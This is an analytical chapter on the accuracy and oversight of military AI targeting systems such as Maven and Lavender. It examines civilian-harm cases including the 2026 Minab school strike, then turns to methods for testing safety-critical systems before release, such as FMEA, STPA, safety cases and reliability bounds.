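The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures. They measure object recognition, not how often a strike hit the wrong people.

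The article does not say how many images the test used, or whether an "error" was a missed object, a false detection or a wrong label. The type of error makes a large difference in practice. If 60 percent is the sensitivity, Maven would find 60 of 100 tanks in an area of 50 square kilometres. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. At that rate, it would also make 500 false detections in the same area, and only 60 of its 560 detections, or 11 percent, would be tanks.

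An overall accuracy of 60 percent also depends on the weather during the test. If a quarter of the images showed bad conditions and Maven identified 30 percent of those correctly, it must have identified 70 percent of the others correctly to average 60. In a winter campaign with bad conditions in three-quarters of the images, the same model would average 40 percent.

A tool that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful, because analysts can review only a small part of the material. A technology officer at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. If analysts have time for a tenth of the images and find 84 percent of the objects in them, they find 8.4 percent of all the objects. A model that searches every image and finds 60 percent of the objects is far more useful, provided that somebody checks its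 suggestions before anyone acts on them.

Newer public figures are scarce. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's computer vision in 2022, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved its models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no numbers. It has set up a formal evaluation scheme, and MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that two models, one of them from Maven, had passed. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency tested its models in snow or against camouflaged targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

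The Air Force has also tested AI tools that plan operations. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the tools worked quickly but made subtle mistakes, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Experienced planners may be needed to notice such mistakes, so a unit that replaces them with software could lose its best way of catching the software's errors.

### The same model in a different place

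Manson's book gives an example of distribution shift. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against thick green jungle than they had against dusty yellow ground. In UAS Vision, Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw the early project, described a milder version of the problem. A new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that weren't in the training video, so he wanted the team to refine the models during the first five days of any deployment.

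In Ukraine, Maven's models at first performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Americans gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight. Training one model could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and in 2021–22 the team cut more than 1,500 models to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. On the busiest day, US forces passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine. Retraining evidently made Maven useful in the new conditions, but doing it overnight leaves little time for testing, and a model's old accuracy figure no longer applies after it is retrained.

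Poor accuracy is easier to manage when a model's confidence falls with it. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental Air Force model in 2021 whose confidence stayed high when its accuracy was poor. Testers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. With the second sensor, the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, but it reported 90 percent confidence.

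For every 1,000 detections, a user who believed that confidence would expect 100 errors and get 750. The usual safeguard, sending low-confidence cases to a human, would also fail because most of the model's mistakes would have high confidence scores. Simpson blamed the training data. The Air Force could have collected pictures from more angles, though pictures of an enemy's missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians for a driverless car. His figures are approximate and describe one experimental program, so they show that calibration can fail this badly but not how often it does.

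### A correct detection at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, identifies the occupants as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

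The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

Maven's detection would count as correct in an accuracy test, because there was a vehicle on the road. The model did not determine who was inside or whether they were a threat. If the labourers were civilians, as they appear to have been, the mistake was in judging them a threat, but the detection contributed by drawing attention to a vehicle that people had overlooked. Detecting more objects can therefore increase civilian harm if the people who judge them do not also get better information.

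The same ability could prevent deaths. Just before another US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team later ran the video through its software, the model detected him in less than a second.

### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. He reports that civilian harm rose afterward and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. Showing that Maven caused the increase would require much stronger evidence than a comparison of two periods.

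In March 2017 President Trump loosened the limits on US strikes in parts of Somalia, and the air campaign grew. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each strike becomes safer. Looser rules could also raise deaths per strike, with or without any software.

Maven's arrival date also doesn't reliably show when it began to influence strikes, because operators in Somalia disconnected it at first. The number of strikes that used its models remains classified. An investigator with that information could compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Even then, the comparison could make Maven look more dangerous than it was if commanders used it mainly in difficult cases.

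The two sides also disagree on how many civilians died. In 2020 US Africa Command said that hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child. The Intercept (2020) contrasted this with much higher estimates from Airwars and with the command's own documents, which listed reports that attacks in the first half of 2019 had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command's total looks doubtfully low, but a count based on local reports can also rise simply because reporting improves.

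The more cautious part of Shabibi's finding is better supported. He found no evidence in Somalia for the claim by Maven's supporters that it saves lives by making strikes more accurate. The supporters' own evidence is often speculative. One member of the Maven team claimed that ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul would have lived if the military had adopted the team's AI sooner. That strike did not use Maven, so the claim depends on what the software would have detected and whether anyone would have acted on it.

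Poor records make it hard to measure accuracy even for recent strikes. In February 2024 US aircraft struck targets in Iraq, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify them. The Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Yet Central Command later said it "did not know" about AI's role, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the military does not record which strikes used the tool, it cannot calculate how often those strikes go wrong.

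### Lavender and the list of 37,000

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an account of AI targeting in Gaza. Six intelligence officers described the Lavender system to Abraham. Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, reportedly built it to process large amounts of data and find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, a person with several incriminating features got a high rating and automatically became a potential target.

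Four of the officers said Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 men at one stage early in the war, according to a Guardian report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets*. The Guardian relied on the same officers' testimony to Abraham, so its report is not independent confirmation. The officers had worked with such systems and described them in detail, but they were anonymous and outsiders could not inspect the data.

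According to these accounts, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. Internal checks had found that at least 10 percent of the targets had no apparent connection to Hamas.

The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence (Fortune, 2024) and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently. A database that combines records and produces a rating could fit both descriptions, so part of the dispute may be about wording. But the two sides also disagree about whether being on the list was enough to authorise an attack. Logs of what each analyst opened before approving a target would help settle this, but they are not public.

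### What a 10 percent error rate would mean

If 10 percent of 37,000 people had no connection to Hamas, the list wrongly included 3,700 of them. The number of deaths from these errors could be lower or higher, because the army may not have attacked everyone on the list, and a strike on a wrongly listed man at home could also kill his family or neighbours.

The 10 percent is a share of the people marked, which means a positive predictive value of 90 percent. To reach that figure, Lavender would have to be right about nearly everyone who was not a militant. If it scored 500,000 men, of whom 35,000 were militants, wrongly marking 3,700 of the other 465,000 would be an error rate of only 0.8 percent among non-militants. A developer could truthfully report that the system cleared more than 99 percent of non-militants, even though one in ten of the men it marked was not a militant.

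An average error rate for the whole list also doesn't show which names are most doubtful. A system that ranks people by score will usually make more mistakes near the threshold. The hypothetical list below contains 3,700 errors, half of them among the 10,000 lowest-scoring names.

| Names, from highest score to lowest | Share wrongly marked | People wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| First 17,000 | 5% | 850 |
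| Next 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Last 10,000 | 18.5% | 1,850 |
| All 37,000 | 10% | 3,700 |

If commanders asked for another 10,000 targets and 30 percent of the new names were wrong, the list would gain 3,000 errors. Its overall error rate would rise to about 14 percent, but officers working through the new names would find errors at more than twice that rate.

Checking only a small sample adds further uncertainty. If analysts examined 300 randomly chosen names and found 30 errors, the true error rate would probably be between about 7 and 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000.

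Checking more names would narrow that range but would not keep the result valid as the war changed. People in Gaza fled their homes, lost phones and shared them, so data that once pointed to the right man could later point to someone else. If the analysts judged Hamas membership using the same intelligence as Lavender, they could have missed errors caused by false records, and the true error rate could be higher than 10 percent. It could also be lower, because some men counted as errors may have had connections to Hamas that the analysts did not find.

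### Twenty seconds for each name

Officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, according to Abraham's report, excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). The officers said they mainly checked that the target was male. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

This check could catch cases where Lavender had marked a woman, but it missed the most common error that one officer described. Lavender used phones to identify suspects, and ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (2024) quotes the officer as saying that a suspect might have given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". Any of them would pass the check because they are male. The officer said he had added nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval".

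Automation bias may have made the reviews worse, but even an alert and sceptical officer could not have found this error by checking the target's sex. He would have needed recent evidence of who was carrying the phone, and time to examine that evidence.

Maven's reviewers could face a similar shortage of time. One officer quoted in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In exercises in 2023–24, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000, according to CSIS. If 20 people each worked 12 hours and reviewed 5,000 targets a day between them, they would have less than three minutes for each. CSIS argues that the system speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour, because people no longer spend most of their time gathering data. That may be true when the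 team uses the time saved to examine each target, but reviewers have no more time for each one if commanders use it to process five times as many.

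## The Minab school strike: an outdated record passed every check

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The fault seems to have begun years earlier, in an intelligence database that still listed the school building as part of the military base next door. People soon suspected AI instead, because the US military was using the Maven Smart System to suggest and rank targets in the campaign.

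### What happened at the school

The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once included the school building. Some pupils were officers' children and others came from local families, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). That morning the staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Some parents had already arrived when the first missile hit. At least two missiles struck the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, according to *USIR260228a* (2026), the incident record by the monitoring group Airwars. Iran's education ministry counted three missiles.

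There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missiles. Eight munitions experts identified a Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of a strike on a building near the school, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has them. Human Rights Watch (2026) found signs of highly accurate guided weapons, which makes a stray missile unlikely. Within two weeks, officials said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and attributed the strike to a targeting mistake during an attack on the base, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

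The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

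Death tolls vary by source:

| Source | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media and authorities, March | 168 to 175 | Early counts |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, 2 other adults and a fetus |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 identified by name, including 123 children |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 children and 26 teachers |

The Drop Site figures appear in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The prosecutor's figure replaced the earlier official total of 168, and Airwars found independent sources for nearly all of the names behind the new figure. An early overcount is plausible, because an Iranian official said rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies. Iranian officials and state media still use 168, as in Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly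 Minab School Strike* (2026), but a total of 156 or 157 has better support.

### An unpublished investigation

The US military finished the first two stages of its routine damage assessment within a week. In the third stage, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would normally examine all the satellite images and other intelligence on the site. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it. A general from outside Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly submitted the first version of that investigation's report in April.

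The Pentagon had not released the report on the strike by early December. In October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were planning to hold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, but other officials said the report had been nearly complete for months.

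Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations. Outsiders can't compare their accounts with the report, and officials at one agency may have reasons to blame another. The satellite images are public, as are the statements of Palantir, which makes Maven.

### How the record went out of date

The DIA keeps a database of potential targets and assigns each entry to an organisation that has to keep it up to date. For the Minab site, this was probably either the DIA itself or Centcom's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post. Neither corrected the entry as the site changed:

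- In 2013, satellite images showed the school building and the base as one compound.
- By early 2016, walls separated them and the school had its own entrances.
- By 2017, an outdoor play area was visible.
- In 2018, an image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
- In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them.
- In February 2026, Centcom officers used the DIA's outdated data to set the coordinates for the strike.

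The analyst had used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the remarks never reached the people who chose targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

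The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering information by hand. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing weaknesses in the system. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

Even a carefully made record becomes less reliable with age. If 1 percent of sites changed use each year, nearly 10 percent of ten-year-old entries would be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Most of those changes would be harmless, such as a barracks becoming a warehouse. But an officer who sees only the current classification cannot tell whether it was checked recently or a decade ago.

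The New York Times reported that the images used for the target were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. If so, their age alone does not explain the mistake, because commercial images from 2018 already showed the playground. To catch the mistake, someone would also have had to look closely enough to recognise a school, or compare the images with older ones and ask why the base had a new wall across it.

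### Why the reviews agreed

Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving little time for planning. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation. The school's entry passed through intelligence staff, imagery and targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation said confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout.

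Each of these people could have done their job competently and still approved the strike. For example, a lawyer might correctly conclude that an IRGC naval base is a lawful target without knowing that the building at those coordinates was a school. The reviews failed together because they relied on the same record, which made this a common-cause failure.

Several other checks could have exposed the error:

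| Check | Why it might have helped | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Target vetting | Tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target | Optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it |
| Alerts about old intelligence | Show that an entry needs checking again | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Computer comparison of images | Finds changes such as new walls | It is unclear whether anyone asked for it |
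| Civilian-harm team | Looks specifically for civilians at risk | Did not review the site |
| No-strike list | Identifies schools, hospitals and other protected sites | Known within the Pentagon to be out of date |

The alerts may be the most important detail. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned that the intelligence needed rechecking, and that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" (also reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). If the sources are right, the system had detected a symptom of the fault, and commanders chose to go ahead anyway.

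That account is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone was confident in the record. Both could be true if senior commanders waived the warnings for a large batch of targets, and later reviewers never saw the warnings or assumed that somebody had dealt with them. The published report might settle this, and the remedy depends on the answer. If nobody saw the warnings, the software needs to be improved, but if commanders overruled them, there needs to be a rule about who may do so and what they must check first.

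The computer image comparison depended on a person first noticing that something was wrong. Reviewers normally look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any with anomalies for computer analysis, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Running the comparison on every target would have removed that dependence.

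### Fewer people to look for civilians

Staffing on civilian-harm teams across the Defense Department had fallen by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. These figures come from Bloomberg's investigation, as described in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

Such a cut would greatly reduce the time available to review each target. Ten people working 12 hours a day for three days would have nearly 22 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while one person would have about two. A reviewer might find a school on Google Maps in two minutes, but would have no time left to resolve a doubtful case.

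Hegseth also cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, who headed its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office from updating the no-strike lists. Maven's map can outline only the no-strike sites that someone has recorded. A hurried user may take a missing outline as evidence that no school is there.

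The cuts probably removed a chance to catch the error, but they did not cause it. The target record had been wrong for about ten years, including years when the teams were larger. Bryant said the no-strike list was already out of date when he worked at the Pentagon. Even a team of ten might have concentrated on targets in crowded cities and skipped a building listed as part of a base.

### How much of the blame belongs to AI?

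In March, former military officials told Albergotti, of the news site Semafor, that people were to blame. The compound was a fixed site that had probably been on US target lists for years. The officials said that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and that the mistake was in data that human analysts had collected and failed to correct. A former senior defence official similarly warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI had caused the strike.

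Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. A system designed to search public sources might well have found it, which is a reason to build one, but this does not show that the AI the military used was irrelevant.

In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found three main failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users at Centcom expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

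Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. The government may have had to keep the record accurate, but that does not explain why users relied on a check that Maven did not perform. Even if the software worked as specified, clear training about what it could not do might have prevented the misunderstanding.

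The two accounts are largely compatible. Semafor's sources describe how the fault entered the system, and Bloomberg's describe one reason nobody caught it. Bloomberg's sources were involved in the Pentagon's review, whereas Semafor published before the investigator had submitted any findings. Bloomberg's account therefore deserves more weight on the question of overreliance, although outsiders cannot check either one.

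The evidence does not support the claim that AI decided to bomb a school. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that people always make the final decision to strike. A former CIA director quoted by NDTV (2026) also said he believed that a person "helped by AI" made the decision. The software may still have contributed, because the decision may have depended heavily on what Maven displayed.

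The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less certain. Claude was part of Maven during the campaign. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents, while The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested and ranked targets, and that Maven and Claude together sped up the campaign. None of these accounts establishes that Claude processed the Minab record or produced a false statement about it. Anthropic declined to comment to the Post.

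If Claude had summarised the file, and the file described an IRGC facility but left out the analyst's remarks from 2019, even an accurate summary would have repeated the error. The summary might also have left out the record's date, which could have made the reader less suspicious. To find out whether this happened, investigators would need the documents given to the model, its output and a log of what each reviewer opened. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon had not answered publicly by September, citing the investigation.

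### No model has to make a mistake

An automated system can contribute to a disaster even when every model in it performs as intended. If Maven received a record of an IRGC facility near the Strait of Hormuz and ranked it highly, the ranking may have been reasonable for the facility described. An accuracy test that checked the ranking against the database the record came from would have counted it as correct.

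Speed increases the danger in two ways. The military can act on more bad records in a given time, and reviewers have less time to find each one. In the hypothetical example below, 1 record in 200 wrongly lists a civilian site as military, and a team has 500 hours to review its list:

| | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bad records expected on the list | 0.5 | 5 |
| Review time for each target | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
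| Share of bad records caught | 80% | 20% |
| Expected strikes on civilian sites | 0.1 | 4 |

The longer list has ten times as many targets but leads to 40 times as many mistaken strikes, because the weaker review misses four times the share of errors. The shares of errors caught in review are assumptions, and a real team might do better by spending most of its time on the oldest records.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Maven had cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, but commanders wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and officials told Bloomberg that the pace left less time to confirm targets.

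Reviewers needed information from another source, because spending more time rereading the same entry would not have helped. Some of that information was quick to get. At two minutes per target, four people could have looked up 1,000 sites on a public map in a little over eight hours. Such maps omit many schools, and an enemy could label a base as a school to protect it. So a school label should lead to a closer look, and its absence should not count as proof that a site is military.

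Commanders have good reason not to delay strikes on mobile missile launchers. A launcher left alone for another day may fire, and surprise is worth most in the first hours of a war. This argument is much weaker for a fixed building that had been on US lists for years, because the military could have checked the record long before the talks collapsed.

### Changes since the strike

Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and look for reasons to reject the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They address the right problem, but catching some anomalies does not show how many outdated records they miss.

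Their usefulness also depends on which sources they can search. If they had existed in February but could search only the official target database, they would still have missed the 2019 remarks. They could also increase users' overreliance on Maven. Some users trusted it to find outdated records before it had a function for that, and may check the records themselves even less now that it has one.

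Connecting the databases would do more to prevent a repeat of this failure. Targeting experts hope that MARS and other automated tools will bring scattered information together and compare it with public sources. But MARS has been delayed, and the DIA did not directly address the delay when Bloomberg asked about it. A new database will also contain the old errors if engineers copy entries without checking them.

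Centcom held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, and Cooper has told Congress that the command is working to improve at this. The symposium may lead to better procedures, but people still have to apply them to each target, and Centcom's team had lost nine of its ten posts.

Congress has concentrated on getting the report released. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again in October. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay this by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft is also meant to force the report's release, and negotiators were still working on a joint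 version in October.

Lawmakers have also begun to examine the wider use of AI in targeting. Witnesses at a September hearing said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Iran says it has begun legal action in the United States and four European countries.

The secrecy may have slowed improvements inside the military too. Less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened. But according to CNN's sources, Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the Minab investigators had learned from their interviews. US forces were still striking Iran at the time, and the commanders choosing targets could have used the findings to check their lists.

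## Testing before release

An accuracy test of Maven's models would not have exposed the outdated record at Minab or some users' misplaced trust in the software. Testing before release therefore has to cover the data and the users as well as the model. Even thorough testing can miss a serious failure that is too rare to appear in any practical number of trials.

### What each step can find

A careful organisation starts with the cheapest checks and exposes people to the system only after it has passed them.

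| Step | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and the hazards | Missing safeguards and unsuitable uses | Hazards that nobody on the team thinks of |
| Check the data and labels | Wrong or duplicated records, and a label that differs from what users need | Changes after the check |
| Test on later periods and other sites | Dependence on one hospital's habits or one year's market | The system's effect on its users |
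| Test subgroups and degraded conditions | Weaknesses that an average conceals | Conditions that nobody included |
| Run silently on live data | Late or missing data, and too many alarms | Whether people act on the output |
| Release to a small group | Misunderstandings and overload | Rare failures |
| Run a controlled trial | Whether the system improves results | Very rare harms, and results in other settings |

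The statement of intended use comes first because it determines what later tests should measure. A hospital that had written down "find the patients who most need extra care" would have had a reason to compare the cost score with patients' illnesses, as a label audit does.

Developers often split their records at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the rest. With house prices, this puts sales from the same street and the same week in both parts, so the model is tested on a market it has already learned from. Training on records up to June and testing on July to December removes that advantage, but the test still can't show how accurate the model would be in a market unlike any in the records.

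A good average can hide a serious weakness in a small group. Suppose a model is right in 95 percent of 10,000 test cases, but in only 60 percent of the 200 that involve children. Leaving out those 200 cases would raise its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the weakness barely affects the overall figure. With only 200 cases, the true accuracy for children could be anywhere from about 53 to 67 percent. To estimate it more precisely, a team has to deliberately collect more of these cases. The same applies to degraded conditions, such as snow in a drone's pictures or a missing blood test.

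Silent running, which Mass General Brigham used for Epic's revised sepsis model, can't show how staff will respond to a model, and the model's accuracy can be a poor guide to that. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to it scored 76 percent, and doctors without it 74 percent.

### Looking for hazards in an invented alarm

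Suppose a hospital is planning an alarm for internal bleeding after surgery. A wristband measures the patient's pulse, and the laboratory sends blood counts. A model combines them into a risk score, and the software sends an alert to a nurse's phone if the score is high. The nurse then decides whether to call a surgeon.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team asks how each part of the system could fail, what would happen next, and whether anyone would notice.

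| Part | Possible failure | Effect | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband | Keeps sending the last reading after it slips off | The pulse looks normal | Detects missing readings, but not frozen ones |
| Laboratory link | Sends results two hours late | The model uses an old blood count | None |
| Model | Scores too low for patients on drugs that slow the pulse | No alert | None |
| Phone | Runs out of battery | The nurse gets no alert | A second nurse gets the alert after five minutes |

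Teams often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. The frozen wristband might get 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 and the flat battery 9 × 5 × 2 = 90, so the team would deal with the wristband first. The ratings are judgements, and the product can be misleading. A very unlikely failure that would almost certainly kill someone could also get 90 (10 × 1 × 9), so the team should look at severity separately.

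FMEA works well for broken parts, but a system can also do harm when every part works. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm to avoid and examines the actions by which people and software control the system. Analysts ask when each action would be unsafe, and there are four possibilities:

- **The action is missing when someone needs it.** A nurse silences repeat alerts for eight hours, and the patient starts to bleed in the second hour.
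- **The action itself does harm.** Alerts about ten stable patients draw the nurse away from one who is bleeding.
- **The action comes at the wrong time.** The alert arrives just after the only surgeon has started another operation.
- **The action ends too soon or goes on too long.** A transfusion raises the patient's blood count, so the alert switches itself off while the bleeding continues.

The last case would be easy to miss in an FMEA, because the laboratory, the model and the phone all work as designed. An analyst using STPA would turn it into a requirement, such as keeping the alert on until a clinician has examined the patient. STPA might also have helped with Patriot, because an analyst who asked when "ready" would be an unsafe order could have found the danger of giving it while the computers were in automatic mode.

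STPA can produce a long list of scenarios and gives no probabilities, so the team has to decide which ones deserve attention. Both methods also depend on knowing how people work in practice. An analyst who has never watched a night shift may not realise that nurses silence alerts.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place, with evidence for each claim. For the bleeding alarm, the main claim might be that patients are no more likely to bleed unnoticed than before. That depends on three smaller claims: the alarm finds most bleeds, nurses respond within ten minutes, and the ward goes back to manual checks if the alarm breaks down. A silent test could support the first of these and a timed drill the second. If nobody has tested the third, readers can easily see the gap in the safety case, whereas an ordinary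 test report would leave it out.

Critics object that the people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, so they look for evidence that it is safe and may not look hard for evidence that it isn't. A long document can then reassure managers without making anyone safer. Knight Capital's self-assessment, which did not cover a malfunction in the order router, had this weakness.

A safety case that depends on many claims can also be weaker than it looks. If it needs ten independent claims to be true, and each is 95 percent likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). The best remedy is probably to have an independent reviewer with enough authority to delay the release try to prove the case wrong.

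### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 3, and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, a tester can claim only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

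Very small tests, such as Ontario's two consultations for each AI scribe, show almost nothing. The 3/*n* rule is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78 percent, so a scribe that made no errors in either consultation could still make them in most consultations.

The rule assumes independent trials, but real cases often resemble each other. Suppose the bleeding alarm handles 30,000 readings without an error, but they come from 300 patients with 100 readings each. If the alarm either works for a patient or doesn't, the test amounts to only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 100. If readings from the same patient have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The upper bound is then about 1 in 900, still far above 1 in 10,000.

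The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose all 30,000 trials took place while the hospital's network was working, but the network is down in 2 percent of real cases. If the alarm fails in 1 in 20 of those cases, the overall failure rate is then at least 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the bound from the test. Retraining the model also weakens the evidence from the test.

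In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli showed how quickly such testing becomes impossible. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

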